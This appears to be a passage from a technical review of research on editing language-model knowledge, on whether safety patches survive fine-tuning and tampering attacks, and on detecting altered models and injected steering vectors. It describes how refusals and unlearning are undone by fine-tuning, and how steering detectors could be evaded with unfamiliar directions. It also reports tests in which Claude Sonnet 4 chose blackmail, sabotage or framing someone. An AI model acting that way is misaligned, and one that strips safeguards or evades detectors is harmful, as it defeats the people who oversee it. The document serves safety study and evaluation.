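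A fairer test gave the edited and unedited models the same retrieved text. Llama 3.1 then scored 46.4% on portability without edits, but 26.8% with all the AlphaEdit edits. The edits evidently made the model worse at using facts in its prompt. Models that had already collapsed under MEMIT or ROME still scored zero with retrieval.

Weight editing gives faster answers once the edits are in place. SCR took about 1.7 seconds to answer a question and the AlphaEdit model took 0.83, but adding a fact took no measurable time with SCR and 14 seconds with AlphaEdit. On these figures, AlphaEdit's faster answers make up for its slower editing after about 17 questions per edited fact. Weight editing could still make sense for an operator who expects far more questions than that and can't accept SCR's slower answers.

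Reasoning models pose a further problem for editing, because their reasoning can lead them away from the new fact. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?" but settled on Clovis I. After sequential edits on ZsRE, the reasoning model gave the new answer 46% of the time with AlphaEdit and 90% with SCR.

### Do weak directions explain the damage?

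Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Record an MLP's output for many texts and find the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, next most, and so on. Let s_k be the normal variation along direction k and c_k the change that an edit causes there. The *relative change* is

R_k = |c_k| / s_k,

a ratio that resembles the one in the mathematics of detection. If an edit causes a change of 0.1 along a direction that normally varies by 10, the relative change is 0.01. The same change along a direction that normally varies by 0.001 gives 100. Equal absolute changes therefore distort weak directions far more in relative terms, and if repeated edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

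The arithmetic is right, but it explains lost abilities only if later layers use the weak directions, and the paper explicitly doesn't assume that these directions carry meaning. Suppose a later layer computes h₁ + g·h₂, where h₁ normally varies by 10 and h₂ by 0.01, and an edit changes h₂ by 0.1. The relative change in h₂ is 10. If g is 1, the layer's output changes by only 0.1, about 1% of its normal variation. If g is 1,000, the output changes by 100, far more than its normal variation. The damage therefore depends on g, which R_k doesn't include.

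The variation measured along some of the weak directions may be rounding error. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction varies about 75 million times as much as the weakest, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has only about seven significant digits. Such errors could distort averages across directions, because one direction can dominate the average. After one AlphaEdit edit, the mean relative change at layer 5 was 339, and a single direction out of 4,096 accounts for nearly all of it.

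The theory also predicts poorly which methods fail. After one edit to Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME each had a relative change above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at almost every layer measured, and their average changes were similar. Yet ROME collapsed within 50 edits, MEMIT collapsed between 500 and 1,000, and AlphaEdit did not collapse. MEND, which collapsed first, had a relative change above 1 in at most 14 of the 4,096 directions.

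Much of the measured change in activations may come from something the AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME runs had in common, such as a mismatch with the baseline, and not from the edits. At layer 30, all three runs had an average shift of 9.00 with a standard deviation of 1.66, and three different edits are unlikely to produce identical shifts. One layer later, the average shift was between 0.03 and 0.53.

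Tracking each method as edits accumulate gives better support. The rank correlation between typical relative change and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE, a method that stores edits in added parameters. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, not significant. But relative change and damage both tend to grow with the number of edits, so almost any measure of accumulated change would show such a correlation. A more direct test would add equal changes along strong and weak directions separately and compare the loss of ability. Ren and colleagues report no such test and call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

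The simpler explanation uses only the rank-one formula. An edit shifts the output for every key that isn't perpendicular to u, later layers process the shifted outputs, and the shifts accumulate. This explains why protecting common keys helps, but it doesn't predict when a model will collapse.

### Methods that survive more edits

Liu and colleagues think of each row of a weight matrix as a direction and argue that repeated edits make the rows bunch together. In their experiments, collapses coincided with sharp changes in how evenly the rows were spread. Their method, SPHERE, finds the strongest directions U of the original matrix and weakens any part of an update that lies along them:

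W′ = W + ΔW(I − αUUᵀ).

With α = 1, this removes those parts completely.

The researchers added SPHERE to AlphaEdit and made 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. In the table, "neighbouring facts" are related facts that the edits should not change. All scores are in percent.

| Dataset and method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, original model | 35.4 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
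| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 86.6 | 81.3 | 28.8 |
| ZsRE, SPHERE | 90.0 | 84.7 | 45.4 |
| CounterFact, original model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18.1 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| CounterFact, SPHERE | 52.9 | 32.1 | 5.0 |

The model edited with SPHERE kept its original performance on four general tests, covering school mathematics, logical inference and two kinds of question answering, while models edited with the other methods scored close to zero. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can take many weight edits without losing its general abilities. But on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, the SPHERE-edited model still lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on neighbouring facts. Those facts probably have keys similar to those of the edited facts, so an edit is more likely to change the model's answers about them.

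These scores aren't comparable with those of Ren and colleagues. The unedited Llama 3 got 35.4% of the ZsRE edits right in this test, while the unedited Llama 3.1 got 2.7% in theirs, so the scoring here must be much more lenient. SPHERE also has limits on Qwen2.5 7B, where Liu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits because further ones caused severe collapse. By then the model got 70.0% of the edited ZsRE facts right, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts had fallen from 38.4% to 27.4%. With PRUNE, an older method, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 39.2%, but the model got only 47.9% of the edited facts right.

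Adding the projection to older editors improved them as well, with an average relative gain of 49% on the edited facts after 3,000 edits. This is better evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the method and observing the result. However, the projection also makes each update smaller, and smaller updates might do less damage whatever their direction.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame a different property of the edited matrix. ROME and MEMIT greatly increase its overall size and its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by a rotation or reflection Q instead of adding an update:

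W′ = QW.

This leaves both quantities unchanged. Q solves a least-squares problem that favours the new values and penalises changes to preserved ones. On three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, MOSE did 12.08% better at sequential editing than existing methods and retained 95.73% of general abilities across four tasks.

Keeping the size and condition number constant can't be enough to protect a model, though, because a random rotation would preserve both and still scramble every stored value. The penalty on changes to preserved values must therefore provide much of the protection. A rotation also can't change a value's length, so MOSE can match a new value's direction but not always its length.

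Edits can damage knowledge close to the edited facts without damaging general abilities. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to make 100 medical edits to each of three models. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 81.9% to 83.6%, but its accuracy on the medical parts of MMLU, which the edits did not target, dropped by 28.3%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped by 9.5% on the medical parts and 3.3% on the rest of MMLU.

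Their results also show that no fixed number of edits is safe. With MEMIT, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on mathematics and trivia after only 50 medical edits, while in the ZsRE experiment the same model still recalled most of its edits after 500. The length of the medical edits can't be the only cause, because the edited model also collapsed when they inserted only short answers. Length may still contribute, since inserting whole explanations, as the original medical edits did, may require larger corrections. An operator has to test each model with the kind of fact being edited, using both general exams and questions about closely related facts.

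## Do safety patches hold when the model is changed somewhere else?

Developers also change models to make them safer. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Unlearning* tries to remove a body of knowledge, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon, without affecting the rest. Both usually change the weights. Testing such a patch only with ordinary questions can make it look stronger than it is, because someone may later change the prompt, the activations or the weights again.

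### Prompts and tampering compared

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried to undo both kinds of patch. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved versions at several stages of training, which gave 65 models. They also used nine existing variants of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse. They tested these models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of *tampering*, meaning changes to embeddings, activations or weights.

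For unlearning, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. Their unlearning score is

(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25).

A perfect method scores 1. Representation rerouting, which pushes the activations for harmful text away from their usual directions, cut WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. The table gives WMDP accuracy in percent for five of the eight methods.

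| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Prompts recovered little of the lost accuracy in most of these models, but tampering recovered most of it in all except TAR. The TAR model also struggled to write fluently, which makes its resistance less impressive. Fine-tuning was especially effective and needed 16 training steps or fewer.

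Each attack had to work on any question, so it could not simply force one particular answer, as Fort's perturbations did.

### A short fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate

A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because someone may later find a more effective prompt. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering with a model could be used to estimate its vulnerability to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

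On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So if a short fine-tuning run recovers little, an unfamiliar prompt will probably recover little too.

Success with fine-tuning doesn't mean prompts will work as well. Fine-tuning brought the rerouted model back to 66%, but no prompt got it past 28%, so using the first number to predict the risk from prompts would badly overestimate it. The test also relies on a pattern observed in the 65 models, which all descend from one original, so it isn't guaranteed to hold.

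Gentler tampering was a better predictor. The success of embedding changes, activation changes, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and harmless fine-tuning tended to rise and fall with the success of prompts. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the success of the private attack. In one comparison with four predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results modestly raised the correlation with worst-case prompt success, from 0.77 to 0.83.

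Three underlying components explained 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Three components explained 96% for the nine refusal models, but this is weaker evidence because so few models can't vary in many independent ways. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts on these models, though nine were too few to establish a correlation.

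### What do the defences cost?

In *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each model and type of tampering, the paper searches many settings and reports the highest harmfulness among those that keep at least 90% of the model's previous score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This condition excludes models so damaged that they answer every request with nonsense, which are not much of a threat. Without it, one kind of fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B look very harmful while cutting its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

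In tests of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine types of tampering, every model had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other teams had hardened with ReFAT, representation rerouting, CRL, TAR and LAT, then released. Only TAR noticeably lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model's exam score before any tampering was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave the TAR model only 24%.

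The 90% rule doesn't count this loss, because its baseline is the model after the defence was applied. Judging a defence therefore requires looking at both harmfulness and the loss the defence itself causes.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences themselves and applied each to three models:

| Defence | Ability before tampering | Harmfulness after malicious tampering |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on the two Llama models | still 0.70 or more |
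| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | varied | within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| TAR | varied | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on one model, no gain on the other two |

MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a score of 7–9% is no better than guessing. CTRL's algorithm may not be the cause, since plain fine-tuning on the same data mixture scored 3%.

Some defences worked against a weaker attack. After tuning, Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and only 2% of its data was harmful. Against the full attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless it specifies how strong an attack was tested.

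### Losing safeguards by accident

Hossain and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning also weakened refusals. Average harmfulness after it was 0.35 for the undefended Llama model and 0.26 for the version hardened with CRL. These figures come from the most harmful settings in the search, so a typical developer might do less damage.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of 100 and of 5,000 ordinary, harmless instruction examples. All results are percentages.

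| | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

The Qwen result at 100 examples is the clearest sign that refusal is unusually fragile, because refusals fell while the knowledge score dropped by less than five points. Llama was close to guessing on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, so its lost refusals were part of a general loss of ability. LoRA protected both models well at first, but its protection of Llama faded as the data grew. A lower learning rate might also have protected the fully fine-tuned models, as it protected other skills in the experiments on invented news.

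Extra refusal training beforehand didn't solve the problem. Two Llama versions that had given no unsafe answers gave them 85.7% and 59.6% of the time after training on 100 harmless examples. A perfect score at release is therefore little evidence of how long the behaviour will last. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found the same gap between initial performance and durability with music and instruction data in small models. Mixing some of the later training data into pretraining hardly changed performance straight after the later training, but the models kept more of the skill through the next round of fine-tuning. The study did not test refusals.

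Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained on harmless examples still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after that layer, so almost any difference between two models would transfer this way. The recovery experiments are more convincing. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. Starting each answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

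*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, so single measurements of this kind need to be interpreted with care.

Some weight patches last better than others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary and pruned models after harmless fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness was 0.300 for the ordinary model and 0.036 for the pruned one. The benefit was much smaller in Qwen2.5 32B, where the ordinary model scored 0.224 and the pruned one 0.153.

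### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Fast recovery suggests that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it, though fine-tuning on biology papers might also have taught the model the answers again. The best check is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the answers and compare the results.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training text and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The strongest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, with no visible loss of other abilities. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Since the material is hard to teach even with that much training, 16 steps probably revealed knowledge the unlearned models already had, although the two studies used different models. Harmless fine-tuning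 had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting).

This ranking reverses when the change is made in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models used it and answered well, while models with circuit breaking mostly did not. Models with both defences resisted fine-tuning alone and a supplied passage alone, but no model resisted the two together.

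Newer unlearning methods may narrow the gap. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a patched 7-billion-parameter model still got only 26% of WMDP-Bio questions right after three rounds of relearning, while with a standard method, accuracy rose from 26% to 51%. Relearning is only one test, though, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes another hardened method, leaves prompts and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) to future work. Unlearning can also make models worse at answering harmless questions that contain words from the forgotten material, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes.

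### Too few situations

A patch can also fail even if nobody changes the model afterwards, because its training didn't cover the situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test had become a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

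Another dataset contained conversations in which the assistant advised a user who faced a dilemma. It looked much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model trained on it also did better in the audits. Changing the topic was not enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over, cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment.

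Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to gaps in what the earlier safety training covered. Nearly all of it consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model use tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training requests sped up improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

Narrow safety training can also work on requests outside the training data. The review *SoK* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two older models on one collection of harmful requests reduced successful attacks by 27.9% on that collection and by 26.1% on a new one. The training may have carried over because moving to new harmful requests is a smaller change than moving from chat to independent action.

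Coverage and access are therefore separate problems. All the Claude experiments changed the weights, and the choice of training data determined how far the patch reached. Representation rerouting covered the prompts in Che's tests almost completely but still failed under fine-tuning. Better examples can fix gaps in coverage, but they won't remove knowledge that a later change to the weights can expose. The improvements in Claude lasted through further training at Anthropic, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the results don't show that good reasons survive tampering.

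### Which tests matter for whom?

If customers can only send text to a model, the relevant tests are prompts, including prompts that come with documents and tools. The provider can also screen inputs and outputs, which can catch failures of the patch. If a short round of fine-tuning undoes the patch, there may be prompts nobody has found yet that also get past it, but the result doesn't prove that customers can do so.

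A provider that lets customers fine-tune also has to test every resulting model. Screening the training data isn't enough, because entirely harmless examples can weaken refusals, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. The provider can at least add safety examples during the customer's training or repair the model afterwards.

Nobody can force such repairs onto downloaded weights or recall the copies. So before release, the developer needs to test the model against fine-tuning, activation changes and combinations of these with supplied documents, and to check how capable the tampered model remains. The tests should also include harmless fine-tuning, because many people who download a model will adapt it without meaning to make it unsafe. There is still no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release models with downloadable weights, according to *Beyond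 the Binary* (2026).

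## Who can tell that a model has been changed?

Anyone who relies on a patched model needs to notice if someone later undoes the patch. A customer sees only the model's answers. An operator who builds an application on the model also sees the complete prompt, and an auditor may have copies of both the original and the changed model. The model itself can be an observer too, because an intervention changes the activations it uses to compute its answers.

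| Surface | Customer who sees only answers | Operator who sees the full prompt | Auditor with both models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | reliable for hidden jailbreak prompts | certain, by comparing the text | no trace in the weights | reads the text, but may mistake its effect for an injected vector |
| Input embeddings | no study found | no study found | no study found | no study found |
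| Activations | no study found | no study found | no trace in the weights; probes on the activations were 75–96% accurate | from chance to about 40% untrained, 43–96% after training |
| Adapter | possible within one pass through 500 examples | as for the customer | certain, by comparing files; narrow training often reveals its topic | some models can learn to report a trained-in behaviour |
| Full weights | good even after one training step | as for the customer | as for an adapter | as for an adapter |

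### From the answers alone

A customer can send the same questions every day and compare the answers, but models normally pick tokens at random, so answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. Lowering the temperature, a number that divides all token scores before the softmax, removes most of this randomness. It also hides small changes, because a token with a clearly higher score than the rest is then picked every time, even if the scores have shifted slightly.

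*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* detects changes using *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%. If the token had started with a lead of 1, its probability at the lower temperature would be practically 100% both before and after the change.

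The customer finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Later she sends those prompts three times each again. A changed model usually gives the same one of the two tokens every time. But an unchanged model also does this a quarter of the time if both tokens are equally likely, so a single prompt would give too many false alarms. With five prompts, an unchanged model does this on all of them about once in a thousand tests.

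On nine open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the method reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9 in detecting fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning and random noise in the weights. It reached 0.87 when the only change was one training step on one example. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next best method that uses only a model's answers reached 0.61. In a 23-day test on 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice from Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another. The method does not identify the cause of a change, and in a wider search it found no border inputs for about a quarter of 131 endpoints.

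Customers of an open model can also compare the provider's version with a trusted copy that they run themselves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the provider for one answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts and generate 100 answers to each with the copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its words fall, then find where the provider's score ranks among the copy's scores for the same prompt. Across the prompts, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, and tend to bunch together if they differ.

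A provider might send only some requests to the changed model, so Zhu and colleagues average the detection rate over all shares of requests from 0 to 100%. Their test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on hidden jailbreak prompts. It also detected LoRA training on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and more training made detection easier. It did worse on quantization, scoring 0.39 to 0.64 when the provider stored the weights in 4 bits. With 8 bits, it scored only about 0.05 for two of three models, which is no better than chance because the test allows 5% false alarms.

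A test can also flag a model for a trivial reason. A competing test that compares answers letter by letter flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Other tests look for changed instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, which checks whether a service uses a known system prompt. It computes vectors that represent the meaning of the service's answers and of answers generated under the known prompt, then compares the two groups' averages. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. *You've Changed* (2025) uses simpler features, such as word counts and the share of long words, and could detect subtle prompt injections, which are instructions that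 an attacker slips into the model's input.

### With the full prompt

An operator who sees everything that enters the model can find a new instruction by comparing the text with the approved version. If the text matches but a customer's test detects a change, the change must be in the embeddings, activations, weights or serving software.

Soft prompts are made of learned vectors, so there are no words for an operator to read. An operator with access to the input vectors could compare each one with the rows of the embedding matrix, since a learned vector will almost never match a row exactly. This check should work well, but many operators don't have that access.

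### With both models

By comparing weight files, an auditor can see which numbers changed and sometimes work out how the change was made or what it targeted. If someone merged a LoRA into the weights, the difference between the files has low rank, and intruder dimensions could be another sign of the merge. A single ROME edit is especially easy to decode in principle. The auditor can subtract the two matrices to get the direction of u in ROME's formula, then multiply by C to get the direction of k*, the key of the edited subject. She can then try names until one produces a matching key.

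Fine-tuning may change billions of weights, and a list of the changes doesn't show what the training was for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations instead, using a method called the *Activation Difference Lens*. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences at each position over all the texts.

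Suppose the differences on three texts are (1, 0.4), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.1). Their average is (1, 0), so the part that varies with the text cancels and the constant part remains. To translate this average into words, an auditor can insert it into a token-repetition prompt and record which tokens the model predicts. For one model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary".

She can also add the average back to the changed model as a steering vector, which makes its answers resemble the training data. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it talked about coffee for cat lovers.

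Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models made from seven original models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one was the model that preferred cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, described what each model had been trained to do, and another model graded the descriptions.

| What the auditor could use | Named the broad aim | Gave specific details |
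|---|---|---|
| Difference readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Difference readings and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 test prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The readings more than doubled the auditor's success at identifying the broad aim of the training, and Minder and colleagues report a more than thirtyfold gain on details. The thirtyfold figure is unreliable because the success rate without the readings was only about 1%, so the 29-point increase is a better guide. The standard for the broad aim was also low. For a model trained on false baking facts, the auditor only had to recognise that the topic was baking.

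The method still worked when the auditor compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before chat training, so she doesn't need the exact predecessor. But broad chat training itself left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text shares a topic, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that topic, even on unrelated text.

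If so, more varied training data should weaken the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents reduced it substantially in three small models. With equal numbers of web texts and training documents, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, though one Qwen model still produced some relevant words. The extra text also weakened the intended learning, especially of the false facts in Llama 3.2 1B. Someone who wants to hide narrow training may therefore have to accept a weaker effect.

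A steering vector leaves the weight files unchanged, but recorded activations can reveal it. Subtracting the original activations from the steered ones on the same text gives the vector at the layer where it was added. An auditor without the original activations might still recognise steered ones, because *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can.

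### Training a model to notice

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model during a test, for example to make it behave as if nobody were testing it. The results may be misleading if the model can tell it is being steered. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the usual way to check this. The experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about.

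In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models to detect when a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of the injections and naming 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of the injections. Before training, no model had detected more than about 8%.

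None of the seven raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test, but Gemma 2 9B had a false-alarm rate of 4 to 6% in a separate test that varied which token received the vector.

Rivera and Africa explain the size of vector that a detector can catch with a formula from classical statistics. Assume that the activations h at the injection site follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely they vary in each direction. Steering shifts the whole distribution by αv, where v is the steering vector and α its multiplier. The best test for a known v computes

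s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and raises an alarm if s is large. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Without steering, s has mean zero and variance vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Steering raises the mean to α times that variance and leaves the spread the same. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 8, so that Σ has 4 and 64 on its diagonal. A vector of length 4 has an SNR of α√(16/4) = 2α in the narrow direction and α√(16/64) = 0.5α in the wide one. The table shows how often the best test would detect the vector in each direction at a 5% false-alarm rate.

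| Multiplier α | Narrow direction | Wide direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 64% |

Within one direction, the SNR is the same ratio of change to normal variation that Ren and colleagues calculated for edited models.

The trained Gemma model detected no injections at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. This fits the formula, but almost any detector would improve as injections get stronger. The results for different directions are more informative. Rivera and Africa computed steering vectors in several other ways and scaled them all to the same length. The model detected 96% of the vectors that pointed almost the same way as those in training, at most 3% of either kind built from the main directions of variation, and none of the random ones.

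The formula alone wouldn't predict that the trained model would miss random vectors. In the example, a vector of length 4 halfway between the two directions has an SNR of 1.46α, so the best test for that vector would often detect it. The model missed random vectors because it had learned to recognise typical concept vectors and had been trained to answer "no" to random noise. An operator might evade such a model by choosing an unfamiliar direction, although the vector would still have to steer well.

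### Detection without resistance

Noticing a vector didn't help the trained models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before the training, and the other four models also became easier to steer. Part of the increase occurred because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering and gave the wrong answer clearly, while the original models often wrote gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended answer.

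The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often under steering than the original did. Most of that gap existed before steering, because training alone had raised compliance from 1% to 23%. Harmless fine-tuning similarly weakened refusals in the experiments on safety patches.

Training a model to detect changes also changes the model, with a trade-off between detection and side effects. After this training, Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Scaling the adapter down to 70% raised these scores to 66.5% and 67.0%, but lowered detection from 95% to 77%.

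### Models that notice without training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found a weaker ability in models not trained for the task. Gemma 3 27B reported about 39% of injected concepts at a multiplier of 4 and 10.8% at a multiplier of 2, with no false alarms. Before chat training, the model answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so it couldn't detect injections.

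The ability seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, it first appeared after this stage. Ordinary supervised training on only the better answers didn't produce it.

Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. By default, a group of features in the later layers pushes the model towards answering "no". An injected vector activates many weak features just after the injection site, and together these suppress the "no" features. When they restored the strongest 200 or so "no" features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This mechanism responds to disturbances in many directions, whereas the detector that Rivera and Africa trained mainly recognises one family of vectors.

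Models' tendency to answer "no" by default also hides some of their ability to notice steering. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Training a single fixed vector, which acts like permanent steering, raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. A low detection rate in an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't notice steering.

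*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers steered the model only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether there had been an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, they rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal for "yes" came close to 100% in the later layers, but the last two or three layers weakened it. The same explanation made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so results from one prompt don't show what models in general can do.

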